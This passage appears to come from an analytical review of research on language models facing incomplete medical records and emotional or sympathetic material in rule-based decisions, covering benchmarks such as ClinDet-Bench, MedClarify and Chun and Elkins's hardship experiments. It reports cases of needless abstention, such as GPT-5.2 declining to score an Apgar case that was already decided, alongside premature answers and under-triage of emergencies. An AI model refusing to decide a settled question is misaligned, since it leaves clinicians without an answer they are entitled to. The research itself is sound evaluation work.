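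Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, missed 17% of the findings that notes explicitly described as absent. It marked them as unknown, so the program asked about them when they mattered. Accuracy was 99.8%, but the program had to ask more questions, 1.23 per case. This suggests that even a model that misses findings can be used safely if the system handles the model's uncertainty well.

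The agent's results also show that a language model can avoid treating undocumented findings as absent. The agent was as accurate as the designed method when the clinician answered reliably. On messy notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, it did slightly better than the designed method with Haiku (99.8% against 98.6%). It did worse with the unreliable clinician, getting 83.5% of cases right and answering too early in 2.7%. The designed method's main advantages are that it never answers before its extracted findings determine the category and that it works with a small model.

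### Answering too early and abstaining needlessly

Models that cannot ask questions have done much worse. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, gave eight models 94 short cases based on 16 medical scores. For each case, a model had to say whether the patient met a criterion, did not meet it, or whether it was unable to determine this. If $T$ is the number of points needed, a case with gaps can be decided when

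$$S_{\min} \geq T \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < T$$

and cannot be decided when $S_{\min} < T \leq S_{\max}$. The team tested each model only on scores that it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules should not account for the errors.

One case concerns a 65-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. On the CHADS₂ score, 2 points mean a high risk of stroke, and an earlier stroke alone gives 2 points. He is therefore at high risk if the note records an earlier stroke, whatever else is missing. If the note doesn't record whether he has had a stroke or has diabetes, high blood pressure or heart failure, his score could be anything from 0 to 5.

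The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for all eight models together, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The cautious prompt told the model to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" when unsure. It also claimed that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes.

| Prompt | Complete case | Gaps don't matter | Gaps matter |
|---|---|---|---|
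| Answer only | 98 | 89 | 44 |
| Reason step by step | 99 | 90 | 55 |
| Cautious | 99 | 86 | 64 |

Answering too early was the more common failure. With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave 125 wrong answers, 102 of them after filling in missing findings with plausible values. Gemini 3 Pro did this for a man with an inflamed pancreas. Four of the eight Glasgow-Imrie items were known and gave no points, and the threshold for severe disease is 3 points. The model calculated that at least three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal, rated this as unlikely and answered "not met".

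That answer is a defensible estimate of what was likely, but it is wrong as a statement about the criterion, because the missing blood tests would have shown whether the criterion was met. But ClinDet-Bench counts a remote possibility the same as an even chance, so its error rate is higher than the share of patients the models would put in the wrong category.

Abstention is harder to defend when the missing finding could not change the result. GPT-5.2 was asked to score a newborn on the Apgar scale, where 7 points or more count as normal. The documented findings already gave 7 points, and only muscle tone was missing. Muscle tone could not have lowered the total, yet the model answered that it could not determine the result.

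Watanabe and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless abstentions. With the cautious prompt instead of the simplest one, the share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points on cases where the gaps mattered and fell by about 2 on cases where they didn't. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on undecidable cases and still got every decidable case with gaps right. Llama 4 Maverick did show the trade-off, improving from 64% to 86% on undecidable cases but dropping from 81% to 62% on decidable cases with gaps.

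Claude Opus 4.5 answered 40% of the undecidable cases too early when it reasoned step by step, while the Opus 5.5 agent in Vera Zúñiga's experiment almost never did so when the clinician was reliable. The agent was a newer model, but it also had a calculator, a list of the inputs and someone to ask, and the two experiments can't show which of these helped most. Agents are less careful with real patients' records. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a test by the company Scale AI, ran 16 agent systems on 750 such cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed.

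### How often real records are complete enough

Vera Zúñiga also applied five of the calculators to 584 published case reports from Khandekar and colleagues' collection. The documented findings determined the category in only 52% of them. The share was 90% for PERC, 88% for Cockcroft-Gault, 49% for CURB-65, 19% for Wells and 13% for HEART. PERC's share is high because a single failed criterion determines the result. HEART requires judgements that a case report may not state, such as how suspicious the patient's history sounds.

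The share, 13% in these HEART notes, varies with both the notes and the model reading them. In a separate set of 20 notes, it was 60% when Haiku read them and 30% when Qwen did.

Treating missing findings as normal gave the correct category for 69% of the 584 reports and for 22% of the HEART reports. These figures are weak evidence against treating them as normal, because the collection's own answers do the same. Much of the disagreement probably arose because Haiku and the collection's annotators read the notes differently, since they agreed on only 73% of the HEART inputs.

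Emergency records have gaps similar to those in case reports, even though case reports describe unusual patients and are written for journals. Brandberg and colleagues studied 1,000 patients with chest pain who answered questions on a tablet while waiting at a Stockholm hospital. The doctors' records contained enough information for a decision based on the HEART score in 31% of cases, compared with 75% for the tablet interviews. None of the doctors' records contained every element of the score, so by the study's definition they could show that a patient needed hospital care, but not that a patient was at low risk.

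Some gaps were very large. Only 70 of the doctors' records stated whether rest relieved the pain, while 918 patients answered that question on the tablet. The doctors may have asked without writing down the answer, and the hospital did not require them to document the score. The study left out people who could not read Swedish or use a tablet, so a tablet interview would not fill the gaps for everyone.

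Even a finding that a doctor has recorded as absent may have been present. Among patients with data on sweating from both sources, 131 reported on the tablet that they had sweated, but doctors had recorded sweating as absent for 96 of them. A program that tracks unknown findings would not request information about sweating for these 96 patients, because their records already contain an answer.

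## Gaps in hospital records and short patient histories

Most risk judgements, such as how likely a patient is to die or how soon someone with a headache should see a doctor, have no table of points. A program therefore can't work out the lowest and highest possible totals, as it can for HEART. The model has to estimate the risk from an incomplete record, and the gaps may themselves be evidence.

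### When a missing test is evidence

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation. Suppose the records of 1,000 heart patients are alike except for whether doctors ordered a lactate test. Doctors order the test for 200 of them, and 60 of these die. Of the other 800, 40 die. The risk is 10% for the whole group, but 30% for patients with a test and 5% for those without one. Knowing that nobody ordered the test halves the estimate, because the doctors decided whom to test using something they saw at the bedside that the record doesn't contain.

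Missingness is informative when the pattern of gaps changes the probability of the outcome:

$$P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, M) \neq P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}})$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X_{\text{obs}}$ stands for the recorded values and $M$ for the list of which values are missing.

The same gap can have different implications depending on its cause. If the laboratory was closed, the missing lactate result is no evidence about the patient, and the risk stays at 10%. Someone who copies half of a blood report into a chatbot may unknowingly leave out the alarming results. A model can't distinguish these cases unless the text gives the reason for the gap.

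### Risk of death in a coronary care unit

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether models use such gaps. They took 500 emergency admissions to the coronary care unit from MIMIC-IV, a database of real records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the measurements from each patient's first 48 hours and had each model estimate the probability of death five times per patient.

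One version of the prompt left out missing tests, and another listed them as "Not measured". A third told the model to consider why tests were missing and whether their absence was informative. The last told it to treat missing values as a sign of lower risk, on the grounds that they reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable.

The team scored the estimates by log-loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a patient a 90% chance of survival scores 0.11 if the patient lives and 2.30 if the patient dies. A model that answers 50% for every patient scores 0.69.

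| Prompt | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests left out | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Missing tests marked "Not measured" | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Told to consider why tests are missing | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Told that missing tests mean stability | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Marking the gaps made almost no difference on average, although it raised the estimates for some patients and lowered them for others. The gaps did contain usable information, since a simple statistical model trained on the hospital's own patients improved from 0.58 to 0.52 when its inputs also showed which tests were missing. The open-ended instruction made the two larger models worse because they raised their risk estimates in response to missing tests.

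Only the last instruction helped models of every size, and it told them the answer. It may also have worked partly by lowering estimates that were too high, which would improve the score whether or not the models used the gaps. Most coronary patients survive, so the smallest model's estimates, which were off by 54 percentage points on average, must have been mostly far too high. The experiment had no control instruction that lowered the estimates without mentioning missing tests. However, the instruction tended to help with the same patients for whom information about the gaps had helped the statistical model, which suggests that the language models did use the gaps.

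One sample reply stated that the absence of values for blood oxygen and two kinds of white blood cell "may reflect clinical stability or lack of active infection". The model wrote this after an instruction about missing values, so it doesn't show that models read gaps this way unprompted. The inference is reasonable in a unit where doctors can order any test they want, but with the same instruction a model would also treat a lost result as reassuring.

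The improved estimates were still poor. With the last instruction, the 14B model's estimates were off by an average of 18 points, down from 26. Adding 50 example patients with known outcomes greatly helped the smallest model (from 0.84 to 0.39) but made the 14B model worse (from 0.43 to 0.52). Kobayashi and colleagues found that examples could make models overconfident, especially about patients who looked gravely ill and survived.

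### Missing laboratory values and the next diagnosis

In some tasks, missing values hardly matter. In *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, Koo (2025) used MIMIC-IV records of 8,000 patients who had been in hospital at least twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini used discharge summaries to predict which of 46 categories of illness a patient's next visit would involve. Koo deleted 20% to 30% of the laboratory values in one version, and in another copied an earlier note into a later one, as busy doctors sometimes do.

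Missing values, duplicated text, misspellings and sound-alike words all had little effect on the share of later diagnoses the models found. Gemini found 47.9% with the original notes, 47.8% with values missing and 48.0% with duplicated text. GPT-4o-mini found 36.3%, 36.3% and 36.1%.

This is good evidence that average performance on this task is stable, but the task is fairly easy to do with missing data. A summary without a creatinine value may still contain the words "chronic kidney disease", and chronic illnesses tend to reappear at the next visit. The experiment also had no positive control, such as deleting the named diagnoses. As with decision drift, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

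Koo reports that the predictions were less stable for racial minorities and younger patients, and that small group sizes do not explain this. The figures for race do not support the claim about group size. The table shows the percentage of later diagnoses that Gemini found. The last two columns give, in percentage points, the width of the 95% confidence interval for the original notes and the width expected if only group size mattered, scaled from the result for white patients.

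| Recorded race | Patients | Original | Values missing | Text duplicated | Interval width | Expected width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Black | 1,153 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 381 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Other | 263 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Asian | 240 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
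| Unknown | 221 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The intervals for small groups were already wide before Koo altered the notes, and group size accounts for most of the width. No group's result moved by more than 0.7 points in either version. The interval for patients aged 18 to 40 was somewhat wider than expected for a group of that size, but this was also true with the original notes. These patients probably had fewer diagnoses, which makes each patient's score noisier. Women and men had nearly identical results.

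The one larger change was in GPT-4o-mini's predictions of blood and endocrine cancers in the youngest group. Its score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.36 to 0.21 when laboratory values were missing. Sound-alike words lowered the score almost as much, to 0.23, so the missing values are probably not the reason. Scores for a rare illness in a group of 1,108 people are also unstable.

Race is missing from the records of patients in the "unknown" group. These patients had relatively more injuries, perhaps because staff have less chance to ask an injured person about race. Koo deleted values at the same rate for everyone, so the experiment can't show what happens when one group's records have more gaps than another's.

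### Lower accuracy and unwarranted confidence

When facts are missing, even a perfect reader gets more cases wrong. Suppose a blood test separates two illnesses, and 70 in 100 patients with the same symptoms have the first. Without the test, the most accurate strategy is to name the first illness every time, which is right 70% of the time. A model that does this with 70% confidence is less accurate than it would be with the test, but its reasoning is sound. A model that gives the same answer with 95% confidence is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and the missing test does not justify the error. A doctor might order the test after seeing 70% confidence but skip it after seeing 95%.

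In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) sorted the information in 469 diagnostic cases, mostly of the kind used in exams and medical quizzes, into six categories and removed one category at a time. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

These losses are not faults in themselves. The decisive clue in such cases is often a laboratory result or a scan, and no doctors tried the same cases without it. The figures show which gaps cause the largest losses, but whether a model is reckless depends on what it does when it is uncertain.

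### Headache histories with most of the answers removed

In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that models treat a symptom nobody mentioned as a symptom the patient doesn't have. They say a doctor with a short history should consider more illnesses, order tests more readily and postpone the decision if necessary. They cite an experiment that measured how often a model recognised that it could not yet decide. Cutting histories to 20% of their information raised that rate only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

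Auger and Scott (2026) report the experiment in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They used software to generate 1,000 fictional patients, spread evenly over 33 causes of headache and facial pain. A small language model wrote the patients' answers to a doctor's scripted questions. The full script covered 40 features of the illness, and the shortest transcripts covered 8. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then listed possible diagnoses and gave advice on tests, drugs and follow-up.

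The two percentages are for GPT-5.2 and cover decisions on whether to do a CT scan, an MRI scan or a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the spine. The model could answer yes, no or "inappropriate to decide". GPT-5.2 became more cautious with shorter histories, but it still answered yes or no 86% of the time when four fifths of the history was missing. GPT-5-mini chose "inappropriate to decide" in 3.5% of cases with full histories and 7.2% with the shortest.

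No clinicians read the shortened transcripts, so we don't know how often it should have declined. A few facts can be enough to justify a scan, such as when an older person has a new kind of headache. The models also listed about five possible diagnoses regardless of the history's length, which Auger and Scott take as a further sign of overconfidence. But list length is a weak measure of confidence, since a model can list the same five illnesses with much less confidence about which is right.

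Short histories had a more worrying effect on follow-up advice. Seven of the 33 diagnoses were emergencies that threaten life or sight, such as meningitis or bleeding around the brain. With full histories, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 7.0% of patients with these conditions (about 3 of 43), advising routine follow-up or none. With the shortest histories, it under-triaged 42.9% (about 18 of 42). GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. Auger and Scott assigned each patient to only one length of history, so these figures compare different patients, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

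Some of this increase was unavoidable. If a patient's headache reached its peak within seconds and nobody asked about it, the estimated risk of a bleed has to fall towards the average for all headaches. What the model should then advise depends on the costs. If missing an emergency is $H$ times as bad as an unnecessary urgent appointment, urgent care is the better choice when the probability $p$ of an emergency satisfies

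$$p > \frac{1}{1+H}$$

With $H = 20$, the threshold is just under 5%. About 21% of the invented patients had an emergency, so anyone who knew this and little else about the patients should have sent nearly everyone to urgent care. The models were not given this figure, and a far smaller share of headaches are emergencies in ordinary practice. Every transcript also ended with a normal neurological examination, which makes an emergency less likely. The models had to choose a level of urgency without follow-up questions.

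The results therefore don't show whether the models judged poorly or reasonably believed that most headaches are harmless. Their advice for patients with harmless headaches would help to settle this. If a model handles uncertainty well, its advice for these patients should be more urgent when it sees only a short history, because it can no longer rule out an emergency.

The advice on lumbar punctures is closer to overconfidence. When at most 40% of the history remained, both models advised against the procedure in every case of bleeding around the brain where it would typically be indicated, even when they had listed such a bleed as a possible diagnosis. Only about 30 patients in the whole set had this diagnosis, so the finding rests on few cases. Doctors usually do a CT scan first, and some of the advice against the procedure may have meant that it should wait until after the scan.

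Among patients with emergencies, GPT-5.2 also under-triaged 23.5% of women and 7.3% of men. These were different patients with different illnesses, so sex may not be the cause. GPT-5-mini under-triaged women more often than men too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Asking for the missing facts

A doctor given a short patient history would normally ask more questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticise the study in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of emergencies. They object that the study forced the model to choose one of four letters and suppressed clarifying questions, unlike real use of a health chatbot. Auger and Scott's question about follow-up had the same limitation.

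Sivanathan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the written case, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem themselves. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the drop to human factors such as incomplete information. This explains only part of the drop, because the models often named the right condition during the conversation but the final decision did not reflect it.

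Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which simply telling a model to ask more questions lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. They also cite a study of 13,917 people in which systematic interviews about symptoms worked better than conversations led by the user.

Wong and colleagues' system, MedClarify, chooses its questions by calculation. The model lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each and proposes several questions. For every question $q$, the system estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty:

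$$\text{gain}(q) = H(D) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(D \mid a), \qquad H(D) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$H(D)$ is the entropy of the list of diagnoses, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across them. The variable $a$ runs over the possible answers. With four equally likely diagnoses, the entropy is 2 bits. A question that is certain to rule out two of them leaves 1 bit, so its gain is 1 bit. MedClarify adjusts the formula so that a list of two kinds of pneumonia counts as less uncertain than a list of pneumonia and a heart attack. It asks the question with the largest gain, updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

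In one example, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in the lower chest. A version of MedClarify that chose its questions without the calculation asked mostly about the heart, blood vessels and clots, and wrongly diagnosed a heart problem. With the calculation, MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to the back and whether the man had vomited or drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

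When all six categories were missing, MedClarify was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that answered at once, but only 5.7 points more often than the simpler questioner. Most of the benefit, about 21 points, therefore came from asking questions at all. The calculation mattered more when a single category was missing. In quiz cases without imaging results, MedClarify gained 23.7 points over an immediate answer, while the simpler questioner gained only about 1. The advantage was smaller with GPT-5.1, a stronger model, which improved from 48.1% to 50.4% on one set of 129 cases, or by 3 cases.

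MedClarify also reduced overconfidence. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for the simpler questioner and 0.16 for MedClarify, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler questioner often stayed confident when it was wrong, even after about ten questions.

The simulated patients made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. They gave clear yes-or-no answers and had access to the case's clinical records, while a real patient can't report the result of a scan that nobody has done. The formula also treats all diagnoses as equally serious. A question that separates two harmless illnesses can score higher than a question that rules out an unlikely but deadly illness, so a triage system would need to weight the gain by the harm of a missed diagnosis.

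### The chief complaint and the order of evidence

In an emergency department, information arrives in stages. The nurse first asks about the reason for the visit (the chief complaint), then about the patient's history while taking measurements such as blood pressure. Models tend to do better at the end of this process than at the start. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that 21 models tested on 29 cases, presented in stages, all got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses.

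In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between nurses and patients. The models rated urgency on a five-level scale after the first four turns, which contained the chief complaint, and at four later points. Language models had written 425 of the conversations from real hospital records, and clinicians had written another 50.

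The team measured the models' agreement with the correct level using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large errors most. Given the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. In the 425 conversations, they scored 0.32 to 0.47 after the first four turns and 0.33 to 0.46 at the end. The later turns did not detectably improve any model's score, and they lowered the scores of two of the Qwen models. Letting the models reason before answering mostly lowered scores further.

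Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, settling on a judgement early and failing to revise it. Their own tests with rearranged conversations suggest that order is not the problem. When the team moved the chief complaint to the end, the scores recovered to within 0.04 of the original once the models had read everything. When the team shuffled the whole conversation, the final scores rose or fell by at most 0.03. All of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Shuffling did affect earlier scores, but the models had not yet seen some of the facts by then. In the clinicians' 50 conversations, however, shuffling lowered GPT-5.5's final score by 0.09, slightly more than chance would explain.

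Poor use of the later evidence is a better explanation. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked to. But as the four open models read more, the probability they assigned to the correct urgency level typically fell by a factor of 2 to 6 between the first rating and the last, so missing information can't be the cause.

Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the conversations and could decide at any of the five points or wait for more. They mostly waited until late in the conversation and scored 0.89 to 0.94, which confirmed that the conversations contained enough information to make a decision. The models had the same choice but usually decided after a quarter or half of the remaining turns, and they scored between 0.01 and 0.30. Waiting longer would probably not have closed the gap by itself, because the models had also done poorly when they rated complete conversations.

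The errors put the sickest patients at most risk. The models placed most people in the second or third level of urgency, and all six underestimated the urgency of first-level patients, who need immediate life-saving treatment.

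## Hardship stories and sympathetic parties in decisions governed by rules

The emergency conversations gave the models no fixed rule for turning symptoms into a level of urgency. Many institutions do decide cases by fixed rules. A lender may refuse everyone whose credit score is below a set number, and a university may reject late appeals that come without a doctor's note. Applicants still write about illness, debt and despair, and a model could bend the rule in response. In experiments on such cases, these stories had almost no effect, which is the best evidence that models are not sensitive to every kind of wording.

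### A mortgage application with a plea attached

Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases, three each about loans, emergency triage and appeals against university grades. Each prompt contained the rules, the facts that count under them and a personal statement. In one case, someone with a credit score of 672 applies for a mortgage from a lender that requires 680. Debt payments take up 38.5% of the applicant's income, under the 40% limit, and documents confirm the income. The lender therefore has to refuse solely because of the credit score.

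In the emotional version of the statement, the writer pleads for compassion, describes weeks of severe anxiety and asks for an exception. The neutral version is about as long and thanks the reader for a careful review. In the positive control, the score is 700 and the same rules require the lender to approve the mortgage. A model that applies the rules refuses the mortgage at a score of 672 and approves it at 700, whichever version it reads.

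The statements had three levels of emotional intensity, each written once in fluent prose and once in fragments such as "Please help. Very bad time." Eight models answered every version 20 times at temperature 0.7, giving 16,564 usable answers. The models included GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama-3-8B, none of which was its maker's strongest model at the time.

The neutral statement printed in the paper asks the reader to apply the rules strictly, so it is not entirely neutral. The test therefore compared a plea for an exception with a request for strictness. This should have made an effect easier to find, so the lack of one is more convincing.

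### Almost no movement

The share of favourable decisions fell by 0.1 percentage points with the emotional statements (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Chun and Elkins had chosen 3 points in either direction as the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the whole interval is within that range. The most emotional statements had no clear effect either (−0.6 points). Only Mistral-7B had an interval that excluded zero, with a fall of 2.6 points. It also gave unusable answers more often after neutral statements, which may explain the fall.

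The decision differed in only 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%), so there were also few flips that could have cancelled each other out. Of these flips, 88 favoured the applicant and 106 went against the applicant, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Since the average change in probability cannot be larger than the flip rate, the stories changed the chance of a favourable decision by at most about 3 percentage points on average.

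At temperature 0, the flip rate was higher, at 6.3%, and drift was again −0.1 points. Chun and Elkins attribute the higher rate partly to a different set of models. Some of these flips may also come from a general sensitivity to altered text, which affects borderline cases more at temperature 0.

The stories also had a far smaller effect than the facts, which changed the decision in 82.2% of the positive-control checks. Even if the stories' true effect were 1.7 points, at the edge of the interval, it would be about 2% as large as the effect of the facts.

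Chun and Elkins later added five immigration cases, on matters such as deadlines for asylum claims and the wages of skilled workers. In these cases, the stories raised the share of favourable decisions by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. The effect is real but small, and most of it came from one model, Llama-3-8B, which shifted by 6.1 points. Averaged over all eight models, that shift alone accounts for almost 0.8 points, so the other seven must have averaged close to zero. In the asylum case, accounts of torture and persecution had no effect on any model.

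### Without the instruction to ignore the story

In the main experiment, the prompt told the models to ignore anything marked as inadmissible, and one rule made hardship stories inadmissible. The result might show only that models follow such instructions, so Chun and Elkins tested this by changing the label, the rules and the position of the statement. The table gives the drift in percentage points for all eight models together.

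| Version of the prompt | Drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statement marked inadmissible, with an instruction to ignore it | −0.4 | −4.1 to +3.4 |
| Statement called "additional context", with an instruction to decide by facts and rules | −1.1 | −4.7 to +2.5 |
| Statement called "applicant statement", with no instruction about it | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Rule against hardship stories removed | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
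| Statement placed among the relevant facts | +1.1 | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Rule removed and statement placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |

None of these shifts is distinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that the models resisted the stories only because the prompt told them to. But Chun and Elkins go too far in calling even the last result practically negligible, because its interval extends to 5.8 points, almost twice their own limit for a negligible effect. This version is also the closest to a real file, where an applicant's story often appears among the facts and no rule covers how to treat it. A larger test of this version would be more useful than further runs of the main experiment.

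Other checks support the main result. The models decided correctly with unfamiliar thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, so they were not just recalling common cut-offs. In every reasoning trace, DeepSeek R1 called the story irrelevant before applying the rules.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more persuasive stories, the flip rate reported in the paper was 43%, although drift was only +0.6 points. If both figures were correct, the stories would have changed almost half of the decisions, with nearly equal numbers in each direction. A mistake in pairing the answers is more likely. About a third of all decisions were favourable, so two answers drawn at random from different cases would differ roughly 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 = 45% of the time, which is close to the reported flip rate.

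### Cases that the facts do not settle

Each of the nine main cases has one correct answer, and most models nearly always gave it. This leaves little room for a story to have a visible effect. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of approving the mortgage at 672, and a story doubles the odds. The chance rises to about 2%, a change that a test would hardly detect. If the chance started at 50%, the same doubling would raise it to 67%.

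Chun and Elkins also tested three cases that they considered uncertain. In one, a student had finished 40% of an assignment, and the rule required "substantial progress". The emotional statement raised the approval rate by 8.2 points on average, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. The effect varied widely between models, with rises of 50 points in Llama-3-8B and 36.8 points in Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model answered each version only about 20 times. A 50-point gap would still rarely arise by chance, but it is weaker evidence because it is the largest of 24 combinations of model and case.

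The other two cases add little. In one, a loan applicant's credit score was exactly 680, and the models approved the loan every time. In the other, a patient had borderline vital signs, and the story's estimated effect was close to zero, but the true effect could have been about 11 points in either direction.

The contrast between the mortgage and the unfinished assignment suggests that stories have more influence when a rule contains a word the model has to interpret. Stigmatising notes lowered treatment scores in nine models, in a task that also required weighing the options without a numerical threshold. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2025) audited 23 models on ethical decisions and reports that they were systematically sensitive to negation across logically equivalent wordings. Elkins and Chun therefore found stability in one kind of task and instability in another.

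In the positive control, the models passed 97% to 100% of the checks in four of the loan and triage cases, but only 44.1% for a student's late grade appeal without documents and 55.3% for the appeal of a student whose upload had failed. Both appeals depend on whether the documentation is sufficient. A model that often ignores a change in the documents may ignore a hardship story for the same reason, so its stability in these two cases is weak evidence of good judgement.

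The comparison with people is weaker still. Chun and Elkins estimate that the effect on models is about a hundred times smaller than on humans. They measure both by Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The human values of $h$ are between 0.3 and 0.8, and the models' value is 0.003. An $h$ of 0.3 would correspond, for example, to a rise in approvals from 35% to 50%. The human figures come from other tasks, including studies of jurors told to disregard evidence and problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease outbreak problem. Nobody gave the nine cases to loan officers, nurses or university staff. A loan officer who sees a credit score of 672 and a minimum of 680 may refuse as reliably as a model.

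The factor of a hundred is also sensitive to small changes because its denominator is close to zero. The interval allows a drift of 1.7 points, an $h$ of about 0.04, which is roughly an eighth of the lowest human value. The data therefore rule out effects as large as those in the human studies but do not establish a hundredfold difference.

### A war-crimes appeal

In two experiments on judging, people and models decided the same cases. In the first, published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he could be guilty without having directed his help specifically at the crimes.

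The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received an earlier ruling that such direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and half received one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. In a later experiment, 91 law students decided the same appeal.

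Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. The model decided each of the four versions 25 times at temperature 0.7. The table shows the percentage of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Earlier ruling supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40 | 91 | 100 |
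| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88 | 61 | 72 |

The earlier ruling changed the rate at which GPT-4o upheld the conviction by 22 percentage points. The judges upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction 37 points more often than the sympathetic man's. GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic man's conviction 6 points more often, but this difference was not statistically significant. With 50 answers about each defendant, the experiment can rule out a sympathy effect as large as the judges' in GPT-4o, but not one of a few points.

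The human result is based on few judges. Almost all of the sympathy effect among them comes from the first two rows, where 4 of 10 judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction and all 7 upheld the unsympathetic man's. The judges also upheld convictions more often when the earlier ruling supported reversal, which is hard to explain. They had only an hour, and the ruling was not binding on them.

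Sympathy apparently influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. No student gave it as a reason either, and neither did GPT-4o in any of its replies. A check that relies on a decision-maker's explanation, human or machine, could therefore miss such an influence.

Whether sympathy affected GPT-4o's decisions also depended on its role. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, its decisions still showed no sympathy effect, but the earlier ruling stopped affecting them. A significant sympathy effect appeared when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. They report that GPT-4o endorsed the sympathetic man's conviction more often, the reverse of what the judges did, yet they describe this as more like a human judge.

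The journal version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) also tested newer models. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini showed no sympathy effect at either of two temperatures. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards him at one temperature and neutral at the other. A likeable defendant can therefore sway some models, but not always in his favour. In most runs, the earlier ruling still had the expected effect, which was usually much larger than the effect of sympathy. At temperature 0.7, however, GPT-4.1 tended to do the opposite of what the ruling suggested.

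Posner and Saran suggest that the sympathetic details were lost because GPT-4o received summaries of the longest documents, whereas several newer models received the full text. But by their own description, those details were in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation, as is chance, since each combination had only 25 runs.

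### A car accident and a limit on damages

The second experiment used a case more routine for American judges than a war-crimes appeal. Daniel Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applied to a lawsuit over a car accident that had severely injured a passenger. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

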